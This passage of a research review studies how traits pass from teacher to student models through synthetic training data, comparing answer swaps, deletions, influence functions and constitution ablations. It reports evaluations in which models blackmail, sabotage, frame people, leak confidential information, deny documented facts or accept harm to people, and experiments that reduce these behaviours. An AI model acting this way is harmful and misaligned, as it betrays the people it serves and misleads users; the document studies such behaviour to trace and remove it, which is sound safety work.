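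Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not when they came from Olmo's data. Across the three single teachers, students of higher-scoring teachers also tended to score higher, so the result does not depend on something unusual about the Olmo answers. The students' rates still differed from their teachers', with students scoring higher on blackmail and consistently lower on date confusion.

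Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and then changed little from one teacher to another. The team suspects that something specific to Gemini's prompts, or to Gemini's answers to them, is responsible, but did not investigate further. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because Olmo's base model scored much lower than Gemini's after training on the same Olmo data.

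One weakness of the blackmail comparison is that Olmo may fail to blackmail only because it isn't capable enough. In its reasoning, Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity. The Gemini base model trained on Olmo's answers noticed it only slightly less often than the other Gemini students did, but was the least likely of them to act on it. Lack of ability therefore doesn't explain why this student blackmailed less.

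### How much of a teacher's data it takes

The team randomly assigned each prompt either Gemini's answer or Olmo's, and varied the share of Gemini answers to see how each behavior changed. Date confusion rose smoothly, roughly in line with that share. Blackmail was noisier and rose faster, so a fairly small share of Gemini answers was enough to produce much of it.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) published a numerical dose curve for a trait they had created on purpose. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid them. These two copies and the original model then answered the same science questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers to questions that all three could solve. Students trained on the harm-accepting model's answers learned the science, but they also avoided harm less often in ManagerBench, a test in which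 an agent must choose between its task and people's safety.

The researchers then replaced part of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original model's. The table shows how often the students avoided harm:

| Share of answers from the harm-accepting teacher | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 39.3% | 47.4% | 49.2% | 45.6% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1% | 35.3% | 38.2% | 46.5% | 44.7% |

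Replacing the first quarter of the answers closed about half of the gap. With half replaced, the Qwen student no longer differed significantly from one never trained on the harm-accepting teacher's answers. The Granite student reached that point with three quarters replaced.

This is the reverse of the blackmail curve, where a small dose already had a large effect. An investigator who replaces only some of a suspected teacher's answers therefore can't estimate the teacher's contribution by assuming that the effect is proportional to the share replaced. It is safer to replace all the answers first and then measure the effect of replacing smaller shares.

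### Swapping and deleting give different results

The team next tried to find which of the 10,000 answers mattered. A language model identified five groups of prompts, each defined by something in Gemini's or Olmo's answer: a mention of a date (734 prompts), role-play (540), a refusal (210), a refusal on prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix (89), and a remark that the model might be in a simulation (2,327). For most groups, the team ran the swap in both directions and deleted the group from each dataset.

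For date confusion, the 734 date prompts gave a clear but puzzling pattern. The last column of the table comes from a toy model with invented weights:

| Date prompts | Other prompts | Date confusion | Toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Gemini's answers | Present | 100% |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent | 10% |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present | 100% |
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present | 90% |
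| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Absent | 0% |
| Olmo's answers | Olmo's answers | Absent | 0% |

The date prompts seem necessary for the trait in the second row but not in the third. The toy model shows how both results can occur. Suppose the student's behavior on a dated document is a weighted average of what its training answers imply, with a total weight of 9 for answers to the date prompts and 1 for all the others. If Olmo answers the date prompts, the average is (9 × 0 + 1 × 100) ÷ 10, or 10 percent. If the date prompts are removed, only the other Gemini answers remain, so the average is 100 percent.

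On this account, Gemini's ordinary answers support date confusion only weakly, but that is enough when nothing in the data opposes it. Deletion removes the strongest support for the trait but adds nothing that opposes it.

The 540 role-play prompts gave the same pattern for blackmail. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to play roles, so a student that learns the role-playing also learns the blackmail. This explanation is less secure than the date result because almost all of the other prompt groups also affected blackmail, while none affected date confusion more than their size would predict. Adding Gemini's answers to just the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1 percent of the data, increased blackmail. Role-play may therefore be only one of many ways a student picks up the behavior.

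Deletion can work if an investigator finds nearly everything that carries the trait. *A balloon effect* (2026) compared deleting and replacing single tokens in number sequences from two teachers, one that preferred ravens and one that preferred snails. The tokens marked for intervention made up 12 percent of the text. Leaving them out of training cut the transfer to 14 percent of its usual size, and redrawing them from the average of the two teachers' probabilities cut it to 6 percent. Training on the marked tokens alone gave slightly more than the usual transfer, so the other tokens carried little of the signal.

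In ordinary prose, the signal is more spread out. Tang and Yen marked the positions, about 2 percent of the text, where their two teachers would have chosen different next words. Leaving out those positions shrank the gap between the two teachers' students by 59 percent for Granite and 29 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not shrink it appreciably.

### Why deletion-based attribution misses spread-out causes

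Most training data attribution methods estimate how a model would change if a few examples were missing from its training data. Influence functions, for instance, approximate this without retraining. The estimate is informative if a behavior depends on a handful of examples. But when thousands of examples each push the student toward the same behavior, the estimated effect of removing any one of them can be close to zero.

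Suppose a student model adopts a persona if at least 1,000 of its 10,000 training examples fit that persona, and 3,000 of them do (the numbers are invented). The student would still adopt the persona after the deletion of any one example, or even of 1,500 of the 3,000. An attribution method that scored each example by the effect of removing it would give all 3,000 a score of zero, although together they are the whole cause.

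Deleting all 3,000 would change the mix of prompts, and if the suspected set is most of the data, the student may overfit the little that remains. Swapping avoids both problems because every prompt keeps an answer. It also changes the student more than deletion does, which makes an effect easier to detect. Google DeepMind compares swapping to a common practice in interpretability, where researchers study what an activation does by replacing it with one from another prompt rather than just setting it to zero.

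### Replication with public models

Arthur Conmy, working independently, repeated the experiments with public models. He took 20,000 prompts, mixed in the same proportions as Olmo's SFT data, had a teacher with a known trait answer them, and trained a student from a different model family on the answers. For one teacher, generating the answers cost about $3 and training the student cost about $30.

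For blackmail the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails almost every time in the test. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already had chat training. The role-play prompts made up 4.2 percent of the data, and the replacement answers came from Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmails in 2 percent of runs:

| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None of Gemma's answers | 4.7% |
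| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by Qwen | 8.7% |

The second row pools 450 runs over three trainings of the student, with rates from 21 to 31 percent. Replacing 844 of the 20,000 answers removed about four fifths of the increase, but deleting the same prompts removed none of it. If the toy model held here, and Qwen's answers moved the student toward Qwen's own rate of 2 percent, the role-play prompts would have about 72 percent of the weight.

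Conmy also tested whether censorship transfers from one model to another. Qwen3.5-9B denies documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs about 44 percent of the time. After training on Qwen's answers to the Olmo prompts, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B denied about 35 percent of such facts, up from about 1 percent. This happened even though a classifier had checked all 20,000 training examples for sensitive Chinese topics and the only four it found had been removed.

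He then added 660 questions about China. The student's rate rose to 48 percent when Qwen answered them and dropped to about 5 percent when Gemma 3 27B answered them honestly.

This result is encouraging for repairing models, but it complicates the causal test. The 660 questions were not in the original data, so they can't have caused the original lying, but honest answers to them nearly eliminated it. A successful swap therefore doesn't prove that the replaced answers were the source of the trait, because the new answers may have suppressed a trait that came from somewhere else.

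An investigator also needs to run the reverse swap, in which only the suspected answers come from that teacher. Google DeepMind ran it for dates and role-play, and both traits appeared. Conmy reports no such run for blackmail, so his role-play result shows how to reduce blackmail more clearly than it shows where blackmail came from.

In Conmy's tests, negative emotion also transferred from Gemma 3 27B to the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which belongs to a different model family, although most of the student's outbursts were mild. This means a student can acquire the trait from its teacher on these same prompts. It doesn't contradict the Gemini result, which concerned other models.

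Date confusion still lacks an independent replication. Conmy found no date confusion in eight older Google models, but his test may have been too weak, because it also failed to detect it in three newer Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Flash. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post saw some doubt about dates in two Gemma models, though not much more than in a Qwen model.

### Filtering an agent's data

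Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found a similar failure of filtering in data for agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 sequences of tool calls in which an agent completes a task and sometimes does harm on the way, such as slowing down another program to free computing power. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on several versions of the data and measured how often it leaked confidential information in an unrelated test:

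| Llama's training data | Leaking |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Gemini's sequences with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same sequences with those actions removed | 24.6% |
| New harmless sequences by Gemini | 15.5% |
| New harmless sequences by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |

Removing the harmful steps made no measurable difference. Having Gemini write harmless sequences from the start lowered the rate by 9 points, and changing the generator to Claude lowered it by another 4.5. Gemini wrote both the original and the harmless sequences, so the 9-point drop came from the change in what it was told to write. Changing only the generator would not have revealed this effect. The rates come from many samples of a single test prompt, so they could be quite different for another prompt.

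People can't reliably find the responsible examples by reading, either. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but cause an unexpected behavior, and collected 6,575 of them. Machine learning researchers who read 64 of the datasets and predicted a behavior each one causes were right in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A frontier model was right 86 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues selected datasets whose effects language models found hard to predict, so these figures don't show how common such data is. The results suggest that an investigator should ask a strong model what a dataset might teach before concluding that it contains no clue.

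### When nothing transfers

Some of Conmy's own pairings failed. Gemma's answers produced almost no blackmail in the Qwen3.5-9B base model (0 to 1 percent) or in Llama 3.2 3B (at most about 3 percent). The Llama student often wrote gibberish in the test, so its result is weak evidence about transfer. The Qwen student did engage with the scenario, and its low rate has no good explanation yet.

The company CTGT reported a clearer null result for censorship. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train OpenAI's GPT-OSS on financial reasoning, then asked 152 pairs of questions that matched a Chinese subject with a comparable foreign one, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor. According to cgorlla's forum post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, the teacher's scores for the two kinds of political question differed by 45 points out of 100, while every student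 stayed within one point of its own base model.

Commenters objected that financial problems were unlikely to transmit political habits. The dataset was also tiny, with 181 SFT answers according to a commenter quoting the company's write-up. Conmy's student was trained on about a hundred times as many answers, covering every kind of subject, and had no earlier chat training to limit how much its behavior changed. Any of these differences could explain why censorship transferred in one case and not the other. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* also notes that CTGT tested only one pairing and did not establish why the censorship did not transfer.

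Even a well-designed test can give different results for different teacher-student pairs. When Tang and Yen repeated their experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small, the effect was weaker. The Granite students of the three Mistral teachers hardly differed, although Granite had responded strongly to the Qwen teachers. A failed transfer to one student therefore doesn't rule out that the teacher influenced another.

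### Rival explanations

Google DeepMind listed seven hypotheses for why a trait survives the removal of every example that shows it. One is that pretraining determines the trait regardless of what the SFT data contains, but the first swap is evidence against this for date confusion and blackmail. Subliminal learning is also an unlikely explanation, because the teacher and student had different starting parameters. Three explanations remain plausible.

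The simplest explanation is that mild traces of the trait get past the filter and add up. The smooth dose curve for date confusion fits this, and so does the link between role-play and blackmail, where the trace is a related habit. If this is right, stricter filtering should help, but in Conmy's tests it barely did. The student's average score was 0.68 out of 10 after removing 1,011 emotional answers and 0.63 after removing 1,988, a difference within the variation between runs. Nearly all of the additional answers removed were borderline cases.

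The classifier found only four examples about China, so if traces explain the censorship result, they can't be about China. General political content might contain them. In Tang and Yen's data, the teachers differed on ordinary words such as "how" and "hold" in correct answers to science questions. One could call these differences traces too, but no reader would recognize them as signs of a willingness to accept harm.

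Another explanation is that the student infers a persona from the answers, the kind of assistant that would write them, and behaves as that assistant would in other situations. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* shows that students can make such an inference. The paper reports training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on answers to 1,000 everyday questions, with all mentions of AI companies removed. The model called itself Claude 2.8 percent of the time after training on human-written answers and 52.8 percent of the time after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. When another model rewrote Claude's answers in "caveman" English, the effect almost disappeared in two of three students, so most of the effect in those two came from the style.

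The inference seems to depend on what the base model has already learned. It was strong for Claude and GPT-4o, whose writing is common on the web, and weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5. The Pythia models, which predate most AI-written web text, did not show it at all.

However, a student that takes on a teacher's name doesn't necessarily take on its other traits. A large Qwen model that had come to call itself Claude in 40 percent of answers still described Taiwan as part of China, which Claude did not. Conversely, when Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Google or its models, the student stopped identifying as Gemma but sounded just as distressed. If Gemini's three traits all came from one persona, the swaps should have affected them in the same way, but they didn't. So the evidence is against the traits coming from a persona tied to a known model's name. A persona without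 a name, such as "an assistant that likes to play roles", remains possible, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary generalization.

The last explanation is underspecification, which means that the SFT data doesn't determine how to behave in the test situation, so the student falls back on what it learned in pretraining. This reasonably explains negative emotion, which depended more on the prompts and the base model than on the teacher. It can't fully explain date confusion. When the team deleted the date prompts, the student still doubted the date if Gemini had answered the remaining prompts, but not if Olmo's teachers had. Both runs used the same base model, so the difference must have come from the remaining answers.

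### What a swap compares

Every swap compares two teachers, and the replacement has its own habits. Tang and Yen had other models paraphrase the Qwen teachers' answers to see whether this would erase the trait. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often. But the choice of rewriter also had a large effect. After training on the unmodified teacher's answers, a Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm 14.5 points less often than before training if Ministral-8B had rewritten them, and 18.6 points more often if Granite had.

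An investigator who used only one of these models as the replacement could mistake an effect of the replacement for an effect of removing the suspect. Using two or three replacement teachers, as in the Gemini experiments, makes this error less likely. Student models trained on human-written answers are another useful control.

Some teachers only score answers that the student writes, so there are no teacher answers to replace. When Tang and Yen trained students this way, those scored by a harm-accepting teacher still showed less harm avoidance than those scored by a harm-avoiding one (28.4 against 35.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and 33.4 against 42.5 percent for Granite). To test the Qwen judge in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, an investigator would have to replace the judge and repeat that stage.

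### Swaps at earlier hops

All of these experiments replace the answers that the final student trained on, so they can identify only the nearest teacher. Suppose a swap had traced one of Olmo 3 Think's habits to R1. To test whether the habit came from R1-Zero, an investigator would have to replace R1-Zero's reasoning traces, retrain the early R1 checkpoint on the replacements and repeat that checkpoint's reinforcement learning. The new checkpoint would then generate new reasoning data, a new R1 would train on it, and that R1 would answer Olmo's prompts. Keeping any of the old datasets would invalidate the test, because R1-Zero's influence is already in them.

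The work is manageable for small models. In the owl experiment by Vo and colleagues, replacing the first teacher of a ten-generation lineage would take 300,000 new number sequences and ten rounds of training. Vo and colleagues ran their whole study on one rented GPU. Because individual lineages vary so much, the investigator would need several lineages with the original first teacher and several with the replacement.

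A new teacher's answers will also pass the filters at a different rate, so the two groups of lineages would differ in the amount of data and the mix of prompts as well as in the teacher. Tang and Yen solve this for one hop by keeping only questions that every teacher answered correctly. In a longer chain, the investigator would have to apply this rule at each hop, and the shared set of questions would shrink every time.

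Testing one link at a time takes less compute. Suppose model A taught B, and B taught C. The investigator first replaces B's answers and checks whether C loses the trait, then replaces A's answers and checks whether B loses it. If the trait disappears in both tests, A is a plausible origin. But the tests don't guarantee that C would have lacked the trait without A. A version of B trained without A's answers might not show the trait but still write text that leads C to it, much as Gemini's answers without any dates still produced date confusion. To find out, the investigator has to generate C's data with the retrained B and train C again.

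This final check could take much less work if the retrained B had to answer only a small set of influential prompts again. In Conmy's blackmail experiment, that set would be the 844 role-play prompts out of 20,000. This shortcut hasn't been tested in any of these studies, and it would miss anything that B passes on through its other answers.

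## Working back to the original prompts and principles

Swapping answers at an early hop can show that a particular teacher mattered, but that teacher's habits also had a source, such as a line in a prompt, a written principle or a few human examples. An investigator can estimate the effect of such a root input from the gradients of existing models, or measure it by changing the input, rebuilding every later dataset and model, and comparing the results. The gradient estimate takes much less compute but has a weaker track record.

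### Influence through inherited weights

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose training finds the parameters that minimize the average loss, and m measures the trait. For each unit of extra weight on example z, m changes by

−∇m · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇m is the gradient of the trait and ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The formula uses its inverse because a gradient of a given size moves the parameters further in directions where the loss curves less.

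Suppose a model has one parameter and learns the average of 100 numbers, with half the squared error as its loss. Their average is 2, and one of them, z, is 5. The gradient at z is 2 − 5 = −3 and the Hessian H is 1, so the influence of z on the parameter is 3. Deleting z is equivalent to giving it an extra weight of −1/100, so the formula predicts that the parameter will drop by 0.03. The true drop is 0.0303.

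Neural networks fit this theory less well. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network's loss is flat in many directions, so H may have no inverse. Researchers add a small constant, called damping, to make the calculation possible. An example's influence also changes during training. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on the features of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered it later, when it was learning to separate mammals from birds. A score computed on the finished model can therefore miss an example's earlier effects.

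Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, extended the method to a model that developers pretrain on one dataset and then fine-tune on another. They assumed that fine-tuning fits the new data but pays a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters. If the penalty is α/2 times the squared distance, a small shift in the pretrained parameters reaches the fine-tuned model multiplied by

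α(H₂ + αI)⁻¹

where H₂ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and I the identity matrix. With one parameter, the share that gets through is α/(H₂ + α). If α is 1 and H₂ is 9, a tenth of the shift survives, but if H₂ is 0, all of it does. On this account, what a model learned in pretraining survives best in directions that make no difference to the fine-tuning data.

To test the scores, Chen and colleagues pretrained an image classifier on birds and frogs and fine-tuned it on eight other classes. They then removed pretraining images one at a time, repeated both stages each time, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted change. The correlation was 0.62 when fine-tuning left the inherited layers fixed and 0.40 when it updated them, which is closer to how developers usually fine-tune language models. A correlation of 0.40 means the scores account for only about 16 percent of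 the variation in the actual effects. The influence of pretraining also faded with more fine-tuning. Tripling the examples and steps lowered the average size of the scores from 0.22 to 0.15.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models with up to 3 billion parameters. With light damping, its multi-stage scores were better than single-stage scores at identifying sentences that state a given fact, though still far from perfect. In a case study, the model dolly-v2-3b answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence is on the right subject but doesn't explain the wrong answer, since it says fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and mentions a similar cookie from Kyoto.

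To save computing time, Bao and colleagues scored only documents similar in meaning to the question. That filter alone made it likely that they would find an article on the right subject. The same filter would fail to trace a model's preference for owls back to the number sequences it learned it from, because it would remove those sequences before scoring.

### What a data hop adds

These formulas cover only weight descent. In a restart design, the root input changes the teacher's parameters, the parameters change the probability of each text the teacher might write, and the texts change the student. A sampled word is discrete, either "owl" or "cat", so it can't be differentiated, but its probability can. The gradient of a text's log-probability with respect to the teacher's parameters, ∇log π(x), is called the score function.

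Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, used it to connect a property of a student to the model that generated its data. If τᵢ is the influence of text xᵢ on the student's trait, the gradient of the expected trait with respect to the teacher's parameters is approximately

E[Σ τᵢ ∇log π(xᵢ)]

where E is the average over the datasets the teacher might write. Multiplying this by the influence of a root example z on the teacher gives the effect of z on the student:

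−E[Σ τᵢ ∇log π(xᵢ)] · H₁⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where H₁ is the Hessian of the teacher's training loss. Neither paper contains this combined formula, which is a derivation by the chain rule from their separate results.

The earlier model of Bayesian learners provides a check. The teacher names owls 60 percent of the time, the student sees 90 of its answers, and the student's prior is worth one owl answer and nine others. Suppose the teacher has a single parameter, its raw score for owls:

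| Answer | Expected number | Influence on student (τ) | ∇log π | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 54 | +0.0045 | +0.4 | 0.097 |
| Other | 36 | −0.0055 | −0.6 | 0.119 |
| Total | 90 | | | 0.216 |

If a change in the root input raises the teacher's raw score by 0.1, the teacher's preference rises by 2.4 percentage points and the student's should rise by 2.16. The hop from teacher to student therefore keeps 90 percent of the change, which matches the retention given by the Bayesian formula.

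Without the influence of individual texts, one could train a student on a whole dataset, measure its trait and multiply the result by the summed score functions, but this estimate is very noisy. In this example, it is right on average but has a standard deviation of about 2.6, twelve times the true value of 0.216. Using each text's influence cuts the standard deviation to about 0.007 but introduces a small bias, making the average 0.214.

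Thrush and colleagues proved a bound on this kind of bias for students trained by plain gradient descent. The bound gets looser as the learning rate and the number of training steps grow. They then used the method to train a Llama 3.2 generator that paraphrased Wikipedia articles. After GPT-2 had trained on the paraphrases, the changes in one patch of its weights formed a scannable QR code. In another test, they aimed for a student that predicts text well in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The generator learned to paraphrase in the target language, although its prompts never mentioned translation.

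So a usable signal can travel from a student back to its teacher. However, the method worked only when the influence calculation accounted for Adam, the optimizer that trained the student. With plain gradient descent and a single training step, the calculation reduces to a common simplified influence function, and the generator learned nothing useful. Standard influence scores may therefore fail to trace a data hop. Thrush and colleagues also built new generators rather than trying to explain an existing trait, and their larger students trained for only one step.

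### When the root is a prompt

A principle in a prompt leaves the teacher's parameters alone and changes only what it writes. In that case, an investigator who has the teacher can compute the probability of each stored text twice, with the principle in the prompt (p₁) and without it (p₀). A text that is four times as likely with the principle should count as a quarter of an example in a dataset written without it. The estimated effect of removing the principle is then

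Σ τᵢ (p₀(xᵢ) ÷ p₁(xᵢ) − 1)

This is also a derivation, based on the reweighting Thrush and colleagues use in their proof. It works best for short texts. If each of 500 tokens is 1 percent less likely without the principle, the text's weight falls to 0.7 percent, so a few texts can dominate the sum. Reweighting also can't supply answers the teacher would have written only without the principle. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes standard influence functions as a local analysis of reweighting, whereas a new principle makes the teacher rewrite its answers.

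*Optimsyn* (2026) comes closest to assigning credit to instructions. One model writes rubrics, and a generator follows each rubric to turn a seed document into a question and answer. The influence of that pair on a target model becomes the rubric writer's reward. The method covers one hop and is designed to find better rubrics rather than to explain a trait.

### How errors build up

Each additional hop multiplies the estimate by another uncertain factor. If each factor has an independent random error of 50 percent, the product has an error of about 98 percent after three hops. Bias also compounds. If each factor is 20 percent too low, the estimate after three hops is about half the true effect.

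The true effect also varies between runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the same dataset can yield different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. They therefore predict how the whole distribution of outcomes depends on the data, and find training examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average. Rerunning a lineage adds more randomness, because sampling produces different text at every hop.

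In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) tested how well influence scores agree with a known origin. They trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 artificial tasks. The program that generated them recorded which mechanisms went into each task, such as missing values or a misleading shortcut. When they removed the 5 percent of tasks with the highest influence and retrained the model, its ROC-AUC fell by 0.013, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002 (± 0.004).

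The scores were much worse at identifying the mechanism behind a behavior, separating tasks with the relevant mechanism from other tasks with a ROC-AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62. TracIn, another method, ranked more shortcut tasks at the top than the influence function did, but removing its top-ranked tasks had a smaller effect. A record of which principle guided an answer therefore does not prove that the answer shaped the student. Bouadi and colleagues used a program as the generator, with no learned teacher between the root and the data, so identifying the mechanism would probably be even harder in a chain of language models.

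### Changing a principle and retraining

The more reliable approach is to change the root input itself. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, shows what this involves. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm and used them to generate training data in two stages:

1. A model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply, criticizes its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and revises it. After four such rounds with new random draws, a pretrained model trains on the revisions.
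2. The resulting model writes pairs of answers. Another model picks the better answer in each pair according to a random principle, this time from 16 phrased as instructions for choosing. A preference model learns from these choices and then scores answers during reinforcement learning.

The principles influence the final model through both text and scores. With 182,831 harmful prompts and four revisions per prompt, each principle guided about 46,000 revisions, spread across about 23 percent of the prompts.

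Because the principles were drawn at random, the revisions can be treated as an experiment. If the developers logged the draws, an investigator could compare revisions written under a suspected principle with those written under the others, without training any models. The comparison would show how the principle changed the text, but not how it affected the student, which trained on all the revisions together.

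To test how a principle affects the trait, the investigator has to remove it, regenerate the revisions and choices, and train again. If the rest of the pipeline stays the same, it will use the remaining 15 principles in place of the removed one, so the test compares the principle with the others rather than with no principle. Deleting the revisions made with that principle, instead of regenerating them, would test something different, as it did for date confusion. In either case, the investigator also needs to rerun the unchanged pipeline with new random seeds to see how much the trait varies by chance.

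Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) states that Claude uses the current constitution to write documents, conversations and answers, and to rank possible answers, and that this data can train future versions of Claude. A principle may therefore reach a later model both through an earlier Claude's habits and directly, because Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Measuring the principle's total effect would require changing it everywhere it enters. Changing it only for the first model would measure what that model passes on.

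### What happened to the next model

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested different constitutions. One had principles against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power, while another gave only general guidance, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Preference models trained on the general version were only slightly worse at discouraging the specific traits. The researchers then used the general version for reinforcement learning, and human raters judged the resulting model almost as harmless as one trained with the usual constitution. It would therefore be hard to tell from these models' behavior alone which constitution shaped them.

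In more detailed tests that Anthropic published in May 2026, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took a harmful opportunity in staged scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. It did so 22 percent of the time on average. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model had behaved well lowered the rate only to 15 percent. The researchers then added instructions to the system prompt while generating the training answers and deleted them before training. The best instructions lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and the results were similar when all the datasets were the same size. The trained model never saw these instructions, so a search of its training data would not have found the cause.

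In another experiment, the training data consisted of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted each answer under a prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution, then rewrote the answer with the relevant section in view. Removing parts of this process gave these results:

| Data generation | Harmful behavior after training |
|---|---|
| Full process | about 1% |
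| Without improving the users' questions | 2% |
| Without the final rewrite | 19% |

The final rewrite evidently accounts for most of the benefit, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the constitution. Removing the rewrite took away both the section of the constitution and a second round of editing, while the earlier prompt about the constitution stayed in place. A control in which Claude rewrites the answers without seeing the constitution would separate the effect of the section from that of the extra editing. Kutasov and colleagues would also have had to leave out one section at a time to trace the effect to a particular principle.

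These experiments all changed a root input and measured the next model. None used that model to generate data for another, so they don't show how much of a principle's effect would remain after a second hop.

### The cost over three hops

Suppose an investigator removes each of 16 principles in turn and follows the effect over three hops, with three random seeds per condition. This takes 16 × 3 × 3 = 144 training runs, plus 3 × 3 = 9 runs with all the principles in place. With Constitutional AI, each run would include generating data, fine-tuning, training a preference model and reinforcement learning.

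Even then, the test may not find the effect. Suppose removing a principle changes the refusal rate by 20 points after one hop, and each further hop halves the difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5 percent significance level, one needs about

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

answers from each model, where p is the refusal rate, here taken as 50 percent. Since d is squared, an effect that shrinks from 20 points to 5 needs 16 times as many answers.

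More answers don't reduce the differences between one training run and the next, though. The last column of the table assumes that repeated lineages differ by a standard deviation of 6 points (an invented figure) and ignores measurement error:

| Hop | Effect | Answers per model | Lineages with and without the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 98 | 2 each |
| 2 | 10 points | 392 | 6 each |
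| 3 | 5 points | 1,568 | 23 each |

The smallest lineage counts are too low, because the formula assumes that the variation between lineages is known. With 23 lineages per condition, the full study would take 1,173 runs instead of 153. Testing 16 principles can also produce false alarms. If none of them matters and the tests are independent, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one will look significant at the 5 percent level.

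A better design removes several principles at once. For example, a Plackett–Burman design, a standard statistical scheme, would need 20 lineages, each omitting about half the principles in a balanced pattern. Over three hops, that is 60 runs. Each principle is present in ten lineages and absent from the other ten, and comparing ten with ten gives a random error about 45 percent smaller than comparing three with three. However, the design assumes that the principles' effects roughly add up. Alternatively, the investigator could use influence scores to choose two or three suspects and retrain only to test those.

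### Why the answer may not be one principle

The effects of individual principles don't add up if the principles require the same behavior. Bai and colleagues call many of their 16 principles "quite similar", and found that using more of them didn't significantly change how harmless the revised answers were. Suppose a model refuses 60 percent of certain requests if either of two principles is present and 20 percent if neither is (both figures are invented). Removing just one principle changes nothing, so the 144-run study would show no effect for either. Removing both lowers the refusal rate by 40 points.

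Shapley values could be used to divide the credit by averaging each principle's contribution over every order in which the principles could be added. Each would get 20 points. This divides the effect fairly, but it doesn't show that either principle has a separate effect, so it is more accurate to attribute the effect to the pair.

*C3AI* (2025) offers a way to find such groups before retraining. It sorts principles by statistical similarity and drops the redundant ones. It also reports large differences in how well principles from the same constitution achieve their objectives. A principle may therefore have had little effect on a behavior even if its wording matches that behavior.

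Principles can also conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined how twelve leading models behaved when principles conflicted, and found contradictions and ambiguities in the companies' specifications. When a specification leaves a conflict unresolved, the behavior being traced may come from how a generator model resolved it.

The generator may also have behaved this way before anyone gave it a principle. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 to write their data partly because Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the harmful behavior they wanted to remove. As Dixit found with agents, both the instructions and the generator matter. To separate their effects, an investigator can run two generators, each with and without the principle. If students of one generator refuse 40 percent of requests with the principle and 35 percent without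 it, and students of the other refuse 15 percent with it and 10 percent without it, the principle adds 5 percentage points and the choice of generator adds 25.

The filter or judge can also affect the student's behavior. When Kutasov and colleagues selected training answers with their preference model instead of a prompted language model, the student improved even less. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) warns that preference data can teach accidental patterns, which may lead to sycophancy or an exaggerated style. Removing a principle would not fix a habit learned from such a pattern.

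In the original Constitutional AI experiments, some models ended answers to harmful prompts with stock reassurances, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues attribute this to too much training against the preference model. They also reworded some principles to discourage overreactions, which seemed to help, but the improvement doesn't show that the original wording caused the reassurances.
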